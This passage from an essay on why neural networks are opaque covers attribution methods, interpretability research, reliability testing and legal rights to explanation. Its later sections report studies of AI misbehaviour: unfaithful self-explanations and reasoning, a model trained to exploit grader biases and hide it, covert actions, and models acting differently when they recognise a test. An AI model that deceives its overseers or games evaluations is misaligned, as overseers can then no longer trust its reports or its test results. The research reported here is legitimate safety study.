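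It is harder to divide up the credit when inputs interact. A popular method called SHAP starts from a baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. It then averages over every order in which one could switch them. Here is the result for the exclusive-or network when both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0 for both:

| Order of switching | Output at each stage | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
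|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0, 1, 0 | +1 | −1 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Both inputs get a score of zero, although changing either one would flip the output from 0 to 1, so a person who took zero to mean "makes no difference" would be wrong about both.

SHAP here uses only the outputs for the four possible inputs, so it also gives the same scores for the other exclusive-or network, which subtracts its inputs from each other. Even someone who interpreted the scores correctly couldn't use them to tell which method a network follows.

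### Tests of attribution

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a simple test of methods that explain an image classifier by highlighting the parts of a picture that mattered most. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and checked whether the highlighting changed. With some methods it hardly did. Those methods were apparently highlighting edges and outlines, which look like a sensible explanation to anyone who expects the network to rely on the object.

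Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result. It covers methods with two properties that had been selling points. A method is *complete* if the scores for an input $x$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$

An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever a model only adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, have both properties.

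Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score, and has only the attribution to go by. Let $s_1$ be the probability that her rule for reading the attribution gives the right answer when the truth is "raise", and $s_2$ the same for "lower", each taken for the least favorable model. If she tosses a coin, both are 0.5. The theorem states that for any rule she might use,

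$s_1 + s_2 \le 1$

so she has no guarantee of doing better than the coin. The proof uses the fact that the scores depend on the baseline, which may be far from her own case. For any behavior near her income and any score one likes, there is a model with that behavior and that score, since one can adjust the model somewhere else until the sum comes out right. The class of possible models has to be rich enough to allow such adjustments, but ordinary neural networks are.

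An attribution score can mislead even when a function has only one input. For example, the function $f(x) = x^2 - x$ has an output of 0 at $x = 1$. If the baseline is −0.8 half the time and 0.8 the other half, the baseline outputs are 1.44 and −0.16, which average 0.64. Completeness requires the score to equal the output minus this average, so the score is −0.64. A negative score suggests that increasing $x$ would lower the output, but at $x = 1.1$ the output rises to 0.11. If one replaces $x^2$ with $ax^2$ and draws $a$ from a standard normal distribution, the score at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign about 31 percent of the time with this baseline.

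A worst case might never come up in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets. They used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to judge which way to change an input, or whether the network was sensitive to it at all, and the results were close to random guessing. Some simpler methods that use only the network's behavior near the input did better on tabular data, but none did much better than guessing on images.

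One recommendation is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times to find out. If a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would change the decision, the bank can easily find out by running her application again with that income. This is good advice, but it treats the network as a black box in the software tester's sense, so she would learn what the network does with her application but not how it does it.

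### Can an inaccurate explanation help?

Some critics call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because these explanations approximate what a network does and may not match how it reached its output. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that the explanations are approximations but argue that doctors can still benefit from them. They reason that people also rely on human experts, whose stated reasons often don't match the process that led to their judgments.

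Supporters of explainability research have their best evidence in a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with help from an AI system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system added highlighted images to its verdict than when it gave the verdict alone. They were also more likely to follow the verdict when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Another study found that post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

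Hatherley and colleagues also cite experiments with worse results. In one, explanations with no content increased people's reported trust about as much as real ones. In another, explanations sometimes made people more inclined to accept the machine's output, whatever it was. In a third, people did worse with explanations than without them.

It may matter whether the user can check the explanation. A radiologist who sees a highlighted patch on an X-ray can examine it and decide whether it is a lesion. The highlighting helps her if it draws her eye to the right place, whether or not the network relied on that patch. A loan applicant who reads that her postcode counted against her has nothing comparable to examine.

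Hatherley and colleagues make a reasonable case that these methods are worth using, and they don't claim that the methods solve the black box problem. The benefits they describe are possible even if nobody knows the learned function, so they are relevant to whether relying on AI can be justified but don't weaken the third premise.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people shouldn't use black boxes for important decisions in the first place. She argued in 2019 that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it were completely faithful to the model, "the explanation would equal the original model" (quoted in Hatherley et al.), and people could use the explanation instead.

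One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A judge could memorize this model, and Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. The company that sells COMPAS keeps its formula secret. The simpler model can still be unfair, for instance if the police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same conduct, but a defendant's lawyer can at least read it and object to it.

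This is a strong argument against using a large network when a short rule would do as well, but it applies less to language models. The arrest data come in columns that already have meanings, such as age and prior offenses, and the model only has to combine them. Text has no such columns for irony or legal relevance, and nobody has written a list of rules that can both draft a contract and translate a poem.

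Rudin's argument against explanations is also weaker than it seems, because an explanation can be true without covering everything. A mechanic who finds a dead battery has explained why the car won't start, even if he says nothing about how the rest of the car works. Similarly, a researcher can explain a language model's answer by showing that the model confused one Springfield with another, without reproducing the whole model.

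In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported training small language models with nearly all of the weights forced to zero, which left few enough connections for people to trace. They could follow how one model matched the closing quotation mark in a piece of code to the opening one, whether single or double. Such models cost far more to train and run than ordinary ones of similar ability, so for now they are a way to study language models rather than a replacement for them.

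### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability studies the learned function directly. Amodei describes how researchers first applied it to networks that recognize pictures. They found units that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and could see from the connections that a car unit became more active when wheel units were active in the lower part of the car. In that case, a person could read part of the learned function from the network.

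In language models, most single units respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. This seems to happen because a network can store more concepts than it has units by representing each concept with a combination of units, a method researchers call *superposition*. With two units, one concept might activate the first, another the second, and a third both. This works well enough if the concepts seldom come up together, but someone who watches only the first unit will see it respond to two different concepts and be unable to say what it stands for.

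In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to untangle the combinations by training a second network to rewrite a language model's activity as a sum of a few items from a long list. Many of the items corresponded to things people could recognize. Researchers in this area call these items *features* (a different use of the word from feature attribution), and they call a set of features and the connections by which they affect one another a *circuit*.

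The first model studied in this way had a single layer. According to Amodei, Anthropic later found over 30 million features in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can also turn features up or down. When they turned up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3 percent.

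Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used features to trace how another Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrived at particular answers. Their method, which a companion paper called *Circuit Tracing* sets out in detail, goes roughly like this:

1. Train a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original with 30 million features, most of them inactive at any one time.
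2. Run it on a prompt, and add correction terms wherever its activity differs from the original's. Nobody can interpret these terms, but their size indicates how much the features leave out.
3. Trace which features raised or lowered which others, drop the connections that hardly mattered, and group features with similar meanings by hand.
4. Go back to the original model, suppress or swap a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

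For example, when given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly completed it with "Austin". The diagram showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, as if the model had memorized the pair, but it also showed a second path. On that path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to lead to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

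That experiment is much better evidence than a heat map. If the Texas features had accompanied the answer without contributing to it, swapping them should not have produced the capital of a different state. Checking whether "Austin" was correct could not have shown whether the features contributed.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Nobody programmed a method of addition into it, just as nobody programmed the network that adds modulo 113 to use a circle.

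Researchers found that a language model used two main parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum, where features such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" led to "the sum is near 92". The other used only the last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" led to "the sum ends in 5". The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. They think the mismatch arose because the model learned during training to add by whatever method reduced its errors, and to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written.

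The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also became active where nobody had asked for a sum, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had to produce the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

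The case bears on the black-box argument because people can now describe, in terms they can follow, part of the function that one model learned for one kind of sum. But they had to find that description by experiment, and they would have got it wrong if they had trusted the model's own explanation.

### Can one just ask the model?

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Reading it takes much less effort than studying a model's internal workings, and it is sometimes informative, but it can also mislead. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the model had a suggested answer to a mathematical problem, worked backward from it, and wrote down an intermediate result that would lead to that answer. A reader of the written steps would have thought the model had calculated forward.

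In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, then looked at the cases where the hint had changed a model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. These cases were artificial, chosen because the researchers could tell what had influenced the answer. A model may need to write down the steps to solve a hard problem, and then the writing should be a better guide to how it reached its answer.

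Models' written reasoning may become a less useful source of information. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

### One network, thousands of explanations

Looking inside a network avoids the problem of misleading self-reports, but people might still find an explanation that fits but isn't the right one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on a network that computed exclusive or, with two hidden layers of three units each. It was small enough for them to go through the possible explanations one by one.

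The researchers first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is deleted. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or", and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit on average. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network that computes a function with four possible inputs.

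The textbook's network with two middle units shows how a unit can have more than one reading. Its unit $h_1$ takes the value 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are on. A reader who counts any value above 0 as "true" will read the unit as "or", while one who counts only 2 as "true" will read it as "and". The second reading fails here because the other unit already means "and", and exclusive or can't be computed from two copies of "and". With more units, several combinations of readings can fit.

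Méloux and colleagues also tried the reverse procedure. They started with two possible algorithms for exclusive or, searched the network for places where it might be carrying out each one, and tested each match by intervening on the units. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in 159 different placements altogether.

The problem was worse in larger networks, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, which gives some hope for models that do many things. But the decline was no longer statistically clear after four functions.

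Probably not all of these count as explanations. Deleting most of a network and finding that the rest still works shows that the remaining part could have produced the answers alone, not that it produced them when the whole network was running. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to give a causal reason for leaving a component out. They also acknowledge that they studied toy networks and that the problem might not carry over to language models, though they think anyone who believes it won't should show why.

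They also consider a more relaxed reply, that several explanations are fine as long as each lets people predict and control the network. That seems right for many purposes, such as when an engineer needs an intervention that stops a model from confusing two cities. The reply is less comforting if the explanations give the same predictions for every tested case but different ones for the next, as the two exclusive-or networks gave different outputs when both inputs were 0.5.

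### Finding most problems by 2027

In April 2025 Amodei said Anthropic aimed to ensure that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared this to a brain scan that would detect problems such as a tendency to deceive or a weakness that lets users get around the safeguards. He also said he would bet that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the 2027 goal is much more modest than it sounds.

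Detecting a model's faults is also a different goal from understanding the function it has learned. A smoke detector finds most fires without explaining them, and a tool that reliably flagged deception could be very valuable even if the rest of the model stayed opaque. Conversely, researchers could learn a great deal about how a model writes poetry without finding its worst fault.

Progress toward the goal is hard to measure, since nobody can calculate the share of a model's problems that a method finds without knowing how many the model has. Researchers get around this by planting problems in a model. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

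Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with a planted fault of this kind. Its trainers had taught it to cater to supposed biases in the programs that grade a model's answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and not to admit this when asked. In one test, it answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient for a soup. The researchers found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever the topic, but in only one of 100 cases when the same questions appeared without the chat format. In another test, they suppressed the features related to the biases, and the chance that the model would add an unrequested rhyme to a poem fell from about 48 percent to 12 percent.

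This is impressive, but the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model. They noticed the feature because its meaning matched a fault they had read about. The physicists who planed away the mass were in the same position, but a hospital that does not suspect a particular fault would not have this advantage.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. It doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, which in some cases is the crucial step. They also warn of "a very significant likelihood" that, in a safety check, the method would miss the computation that matters.

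Those figures come from March 2025 and a model released in October 2024, so they may understate what researchers can do by late 2026. However, researchers still lack the precise definition of a feature that Simon and colleagues hope for. To show that it had met its goal, Anthropic would need something like a long series of tests in which outsiders plant faults and people who don't know what to look for find most of them. Ideally, they would also find some faults that nobody planted. Success on a few known faults falls far short of that, so 2027 looks early for meeting the goal.

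### Temporary, like the gap before thermodynamics?

People eventually closed the gap in their understanding of steam engines. If explainability research did the same for AI, the opacity of AI would also be temporary.

Explainability research has already removed some of the opacity. People can now say how one model reached "Austin" and how it added two numbers, which no one could do before those studies. Humphreys's definition allows that better tools could remove more. The findings so far are evidence against the claim that neural networks are black boxes *by nature*.

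These findings cover less than Carnot's result, though. His limit applies even to engines he never saw. The two-path method of addition was found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and researchers would have to examine its successors to learn whether they add the same way. The tools carry over from one model to the next better than the findings do. And if Lillicrap and Kording are right that much of what a network learns is a mass of particular facts, there may be no short principle to find.

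So the evidence supports calling the opacity temporary for a specific question about a specific network, if someone does the work and the method succeeds. It doesn't yet support this for a large model as a whole. An engineer at the hospital who suspects that the network relies on the old scanner's markings could look for a feature that responds to them, suppress it, and see whether the diagnoses change. If they do, she has found a fault. If she finds no such feature, she can't conclude that the network bases its diagnoses on tumors, because it may be using a feature that nobody has identified.

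## Whether tested reliability can replace understanding

The hospital's engineer may not know what her network responds to, but she can count how often it is right. If its diagnoses have matched biopsy results for thousands of patients, perhaps that is all a doctor needs to know. Anyone who thinks so rejects the black-box argument's first premise, that relying on a tool is justified only if someone understands how it produces its results.

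### Trust without inspection

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this position for computer simulations, which take so many steps that nobody can check them all. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but if the machine is reliable, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

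Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism, and it is more demanding than Goldman's. For Goldman, a process only has to *be* reliable, whether or not anybody can show that it is. Durán and Formanek let a scientist believe a simulation's result without checking the steps, but she has to give reasons if she calls the simulation reliable. They list four sources of such reasons. They had simulations in mind but thought much of the account would extend to other uses of computers, so the last column shows how it can be tried on a trained network.

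| Source of reliability | In a simulation | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the code solves the intended equations, then compare the results with measurements | Only the comparison with measurements |
| Robustness analysis | See whether differently built simulations agree | Possible, but networks with the same training data may share mistakes |
| History of successes and failures | Often long | Often short, because companies replace models quickly |
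| Expert knowledge | Specialists judge whether a result makes sense | The same, if specialists can judge the output |

In one example of robustness analysis, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people and their contacts, while the other modeled whole populations, so agreement between them was unlikely to result merely from how either was built.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation the strongest source of evidence that a program is reliable, and expert knowledge on its own a weak one. Verification compares a program with what its designers meant it to compute. Nobody specified the function that a network learned, so of these two methods only validation applies to it.

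Critics doubt that the account works even for simulations. A method for checking reliability has to be reliable itself. A simulation of Schelling's coins, for example, can't be trusted if the program that supplies its random starting positions doesn't produce random ones. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends. That doesn't seem to be a special weakness of their account, though, because someone who explains a mechanism also relies on beliefs she hasn't checked.

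A more worrying objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to John Symons and Jack Horner, is that software errors aren't spread randomly, so the usual sampling statistics may not apply. The only sure method would be to test every path through the program, but a typical scientific program has more than 100 million paths. Ramón Alvarado adds that people who assess a technical device need to know how it fails and where its errors come from, which they can't learn from its success rate.

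Humphreys has raised the related problem that some errors are too rare to affect the statistics but so serious that we should stop calling the system reliable. Durán has replied by proposing further conditions meant to prevent such errors. Whether or not these conditions succeed, the objection seems right about plain success rates. Two networks that each misread one scan in a thousand have the same success rate, even if one confuses two kinds of harmless cyst and the other misses a cancer.

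### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine already relies on tested results without explanations, and is right to. Builders of early expert systems wanted a program to justify its advice using a causal model of the subject and the principles that follow from it. London thinks doctors often can't justify their own decisions this way. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He thinks being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce and check it when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine.

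Explanations can also do harm by making people too confident. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. They knew that survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs did stop the beats. But when researchers tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The doctors had a plausible explanation of how the drugs would help, and only a trial could show that it was incomplete.

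London's comparison is persuasive, but it supports relying on networks only if people test them the way they test drugs. Researchers in a drug trial give the drug to some patients and see what happens to them, whereas they usually test a network by comparing its predictions with old records, without anyone having acted on the predictions.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. The most accurate was a neural network. Another model, made of readable rules and trained on the same records, had learned that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying. That was true in the records, because hospitals gave pneumonia patients with asthma such intensive care that fewer of them died. If a hospital had followed this rule and sent patients with asthma home, some of them would have died. Rich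 Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that the researchers decided the network was too risky to use, because it might have learned the same pattern and they couldn't tell.

More testing on old records would have confirmed the asthma rule. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions would have exposed the problem, but only by harming patients. Someone who could read the rule saw the problem without harming anyone. So even if justified reliance doesn't require understanding, understanding can be a much safer way to find certain mistakes.

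### Are people any easier to explain?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand transparency from AI often apply a double standard, because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. When a loan officer justifies a decision, she cites her beliefs and goals, and nobody asks how her brain produced it. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of an algorithm's decisions should be of the same general type, and that regulators who ask for an account of its inner workings may be asking for more than is useful.

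The reasons people give aren't always the real ones. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. They noticed in about a quarter of cases at most. Some explained the choice they hadn't made by pointing to features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. This is uncomfortably like the language model that described carrying the 1 when it had added by another method. (Müller also concedes that people aren't very good at explaining their decisions.)

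The argument is a good reply to people who want a complete account of a network before using it, because nobody has ever had one for a human being. It is a weaker reply to people who want to know more about networks than about loan officers. We know from long experience that people get tired, favor their friends and misplace decimal points. We have much less experience with network errors such as misidentifying a car after a change to the image too small to see. A network's errors can also affect more people, because a bank can run the same network in every branch, while a loan officer with an odd prejudice harms only the applicants she handles.

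In a 2022 reply to Zerilli and colleagues, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that in some situations we should demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. Automated transportation is one of the areas they discuss, and a 2018 crash in Arizona shows what can be at stake there. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An explanation at the level we accept from human drivers would be that the car failed to recognize that a pedestrian was crossing. Federal investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, each time discarding the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. They also found that its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

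Engineers can fix those faults in every car that runs the software, which they could not have done with only the driver's type of explanation. They could find the faults in this case because people had written the relevant parts of the program. If a single large network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, the engineers might have learned little more than "the car didn't realize".

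### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, 2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning but argues that none of the familiar justifications applies to it.

Some instruments work by a physical process. Mercury expands when it warms, and people who used thermometers relied on that regularity alone, just as astronomers used telescopes before they had an adequate theory of lenses. Once people have found the conditions in which such an instrument works, the physical process keeps it reliable in those conditions. Other instruments, such as simulations, work by a procedure, and scientists rely on them because they know the principles behind it and when those principles apply. A deep network fits neither description. No law of nature connects a tumor to the network's output in the way that one connects heat to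 the expansion of mercury, and nobody knows what principles, if any, the learned function follows.

The network doesn't fit the category of expert either. Experts are reliable because they have good reasons for what they claim, and they can be honest or dishonest about those reasons. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, Koskinen argues that scientists manage their dependence on one another through trust between people who can take responsibility for their work. An AI system can't take responsibility, so scientists can only rely on it, not trust it. Koskinen calls this reliance blind because scientists may never be able to find out what that reliance is based on.

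Hardwig's Anna and Ben suggest a partial answer. Anna can trust Ben if he has tested the network properly, even though she can't trust the network itself. AlphaFold2 earned much of its reputation in a 2020 competition whose organizers gave entrants protein sequences and compared the predictions with experimental structures the entrants hadn't seen. A biologist who relies on AlphaFold2 trusts those organizers, who can take responsibility for how they ran it.

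Duede's comparison with the thermometer is harder to answer. A thermometer has a constant connection with temperature, whereas a trained network's connection with tumors depends on how tumors happened to look in the training pictures. A new scanner can break that connection even though the network's weights haven't changed and it would still give the same verdict on the same scan.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure prove

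Suppose the hospital tries its network on 3,000 new scans and it makes no mistakes. The true failure rate could still be greater than zero, but we can calculate how large it is likely to be. If the network fails on a fraction $p$ of all scans, and the test scans are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is

$(1-p)^n$

To be 95 percent confident, we look for the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

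$(1-p)^n = 0.05$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$p \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$

With $n = 3{,}000$, the upper bound is 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 scans. A hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year could get up to 20 of them wrong despite the perfect test result. Bringing the bound down to one in a million would take three million scans without a failure, which is a serious limit for any use in which one mistake could be a disaster.

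The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 scans were 100 slightly altered copies of each of 30 originals, the hospital would have learned little more than it would from 30 scans, and the bound would be about 10 percent.

The most important condition is that the cases in use resemble the cases in the test. Suppose the network always fails on one rare type of tumor, which appears in one scan out of 10,000. There is a 74 percent chance that none of the 3,000 test scans will show it. As long as the hospital's mix of patients stays the same, the bound still holds, because this tumor adds only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate. But if the hospital becomes a center for treating this tumor, and it appears in 5 percent of scans, the unchanged network will fail on at least 5 percent of them, which is fifty times the bound.

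Buijsman and Durán describe a real case like this, in which a network took over a computationally demanding part of a climate model. It was very accurate on its test set, but it broke down when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees Celsius warmer than in its training data. Its success in today's climate was therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in the warmer climate that scientists wanted to study. Buijsman and Durán concede that computational reliabilism doesn't provide a way to determine the range of cases for which a model is reliable.

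*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) points out that real data seldom fully meet the conditions of independence and resemblance. Even new lighting or an unusual background can make a vision system fail. Duede adds that training can produce many networks that do equally well in tests but behave very differently in use, much like the two exclusive-or networks.

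Understanding how a system works can help predict whether it will work in new conditions, an advantage that testing can't easily match. If a radiologist knows that a network responds to the texture of a tumor, she has a reason to expect it to work on a new scanner that shows texture equally well. If she knows only its past success rate, she has to test it again.

### Why a language model is harder to test than a drug

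A drug trial has the same statistical limits. International guidelines ask for about 1,500 people to have taken a new drug for a long-term condition before approval, so a side effect that affects one patient in 5,000 will often go unnoticed. Regulators accept this and keep collecting reports after approval. They can do so fairly comfortably because they approve a drug at a certain dose for patients with a certain disease, and researchers can recruit similar people for the trial.

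Testers cannot draw a comparable random sample of what people will ask a language model, because nobody has a list of those requests. The model's users next month may want help with a tax form, a divorce or a computer attack, and some will look for requests that make it fail. Independent trials are also hard to obtain, because thousands of test questions may be variations on a few themes.

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions. This definition is hard to apply to agents, systems in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps, because nobody has yet settled what the conditions are, what counts as a failure or how to measure the amount of use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) discusses this problem, offers provisional measures and points out that software engineers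 also began by counting defects, before they had formal theories of reliability. The difficulty may therefore be temporary, but for now a claim that an agent is "99 percent reliable" means little without a description of the tasks.

Language models also pose a problem for testing that drugs do not, because a model's behavior can depend on whether its input looks like a test. Aspirin acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*.

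In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, published a study of training meant to stop models from taking "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting relevant information. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the reasoning to mention being in a test, and more common when they removed such remarks. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that covert actions had fallen partly because the models recognized the tests.

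Later results were similar. At the end of that month Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features associated with recognizing tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In February 2026 the company reported that Apollo, in preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6, had seen so many such remarks that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

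These numbers may overstate or understate the effect. A model that remarks on being tested might have acted the same way otherwise, and a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it. But the experiments that changed the reasoning or the internal features are good evidence that recognizing a test changes how at least some models behave. If so, a bound such as 3/n can be badly wrong even when the test questions are a perfect sample of what users ask, because the model is less likely to fail when it is being tested.

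From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers in West Virginia discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Somebody at some point had written the instructions for detecting a test, and investigators could eventually find them. A language model can also gain the ability to detect tests, but this can arise from training without anyone intending it, and there may be no such instructions to find.

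The Anthropic experiment also shows how understanding and testing can complement each other. Researchers needed a partial understanding of the model's internal workings to check whether a good test result depended on the model recognizing the test.

### What the bank owes the applicant

Testing can show how often a system's outputs are right, but a person whom a bank has refused a loan may also want to know why. If the system is right 98 percent of the time, that is a reason for the bank to use it, but it doesn't explain why the bank refused her.

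She might be given either a cause or a reason. A cause is whatever led the system to its output, and a reason is something that counts in favor of the decision. If the network gave her a lower score because people with her first name tended to repay late in the past, that caused the refusal, but hardly anyone would accept it as a good reason. The bank might later discover that she has large unpaid debts that its system did not take into account. Those debts would be a good reason for the refusal, but they played no part in it. She can reasonably ask for a good reason that also explains why the bank decided as it did.

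Müller says that for now, the aim should be to enable the people who use an AI system to explain the decisions they based on it. He doesn't expect the AI itself to explain them. He also thinks people can demand more justification when the stakes are higher, so a court has to explain itself more fully than a music service does.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case of this sort, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an unfavorable automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and easy enough to understand. The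 court suggested that the agency could instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the material to the authority or court in charge, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The court recognizes that access to the mathematics isn't the same as an explanation. But its suggestion requires surprisingly little understanding, since a bank can follow it by rerunning the application with different data. This gives the applicant a true statement about what caused the decision. It doesn't show that the cause was a good reason, but it gives her something to object to.

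Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people affected by decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems, including most credit-scoring systems. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Credit scoring falls under the earlier date, so a loan applicant probably can't use Article 86 before December 2027.

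People injured by a system may also need an explanation. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, someone who claims compensation for a defective product in Europe generally has to prove the defect and show that it caused the harm. If a delivery drone hits her, its 100,000 other safe flights don't help her do that. If the system is opaque, even an expert with the training data and logs may struggle to establish what went wrong.

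### Judgment in place of an explanation

Some decisions must be made before anyone can explain an AI system's output or test the system at length. Wood and Rebera (2026) suggest in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that the character and experience of the person in charge can then make up for part of what she doesn't know. Most of their examples are military, though they think the argument applies elsewhere.

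Wood and Rebera hold that, other things being equal, people should not use an opaque system. But the limited supply of human judgment can outweigh this default. A commander who has to make too many decisions gets tired and starts to overlook things. If she expects to run out of judgment before the important decisions are over, and neither colleagues nor a more predictable system can help, she should consider handing some tasks to the opaque one. For instance, she might let it intercept incoming missiles but not choose any other targets. Wood and Rebera also propose a check for afterward. If she used the system and still had plenty of judgment left at the end of the day, she delegated too much.

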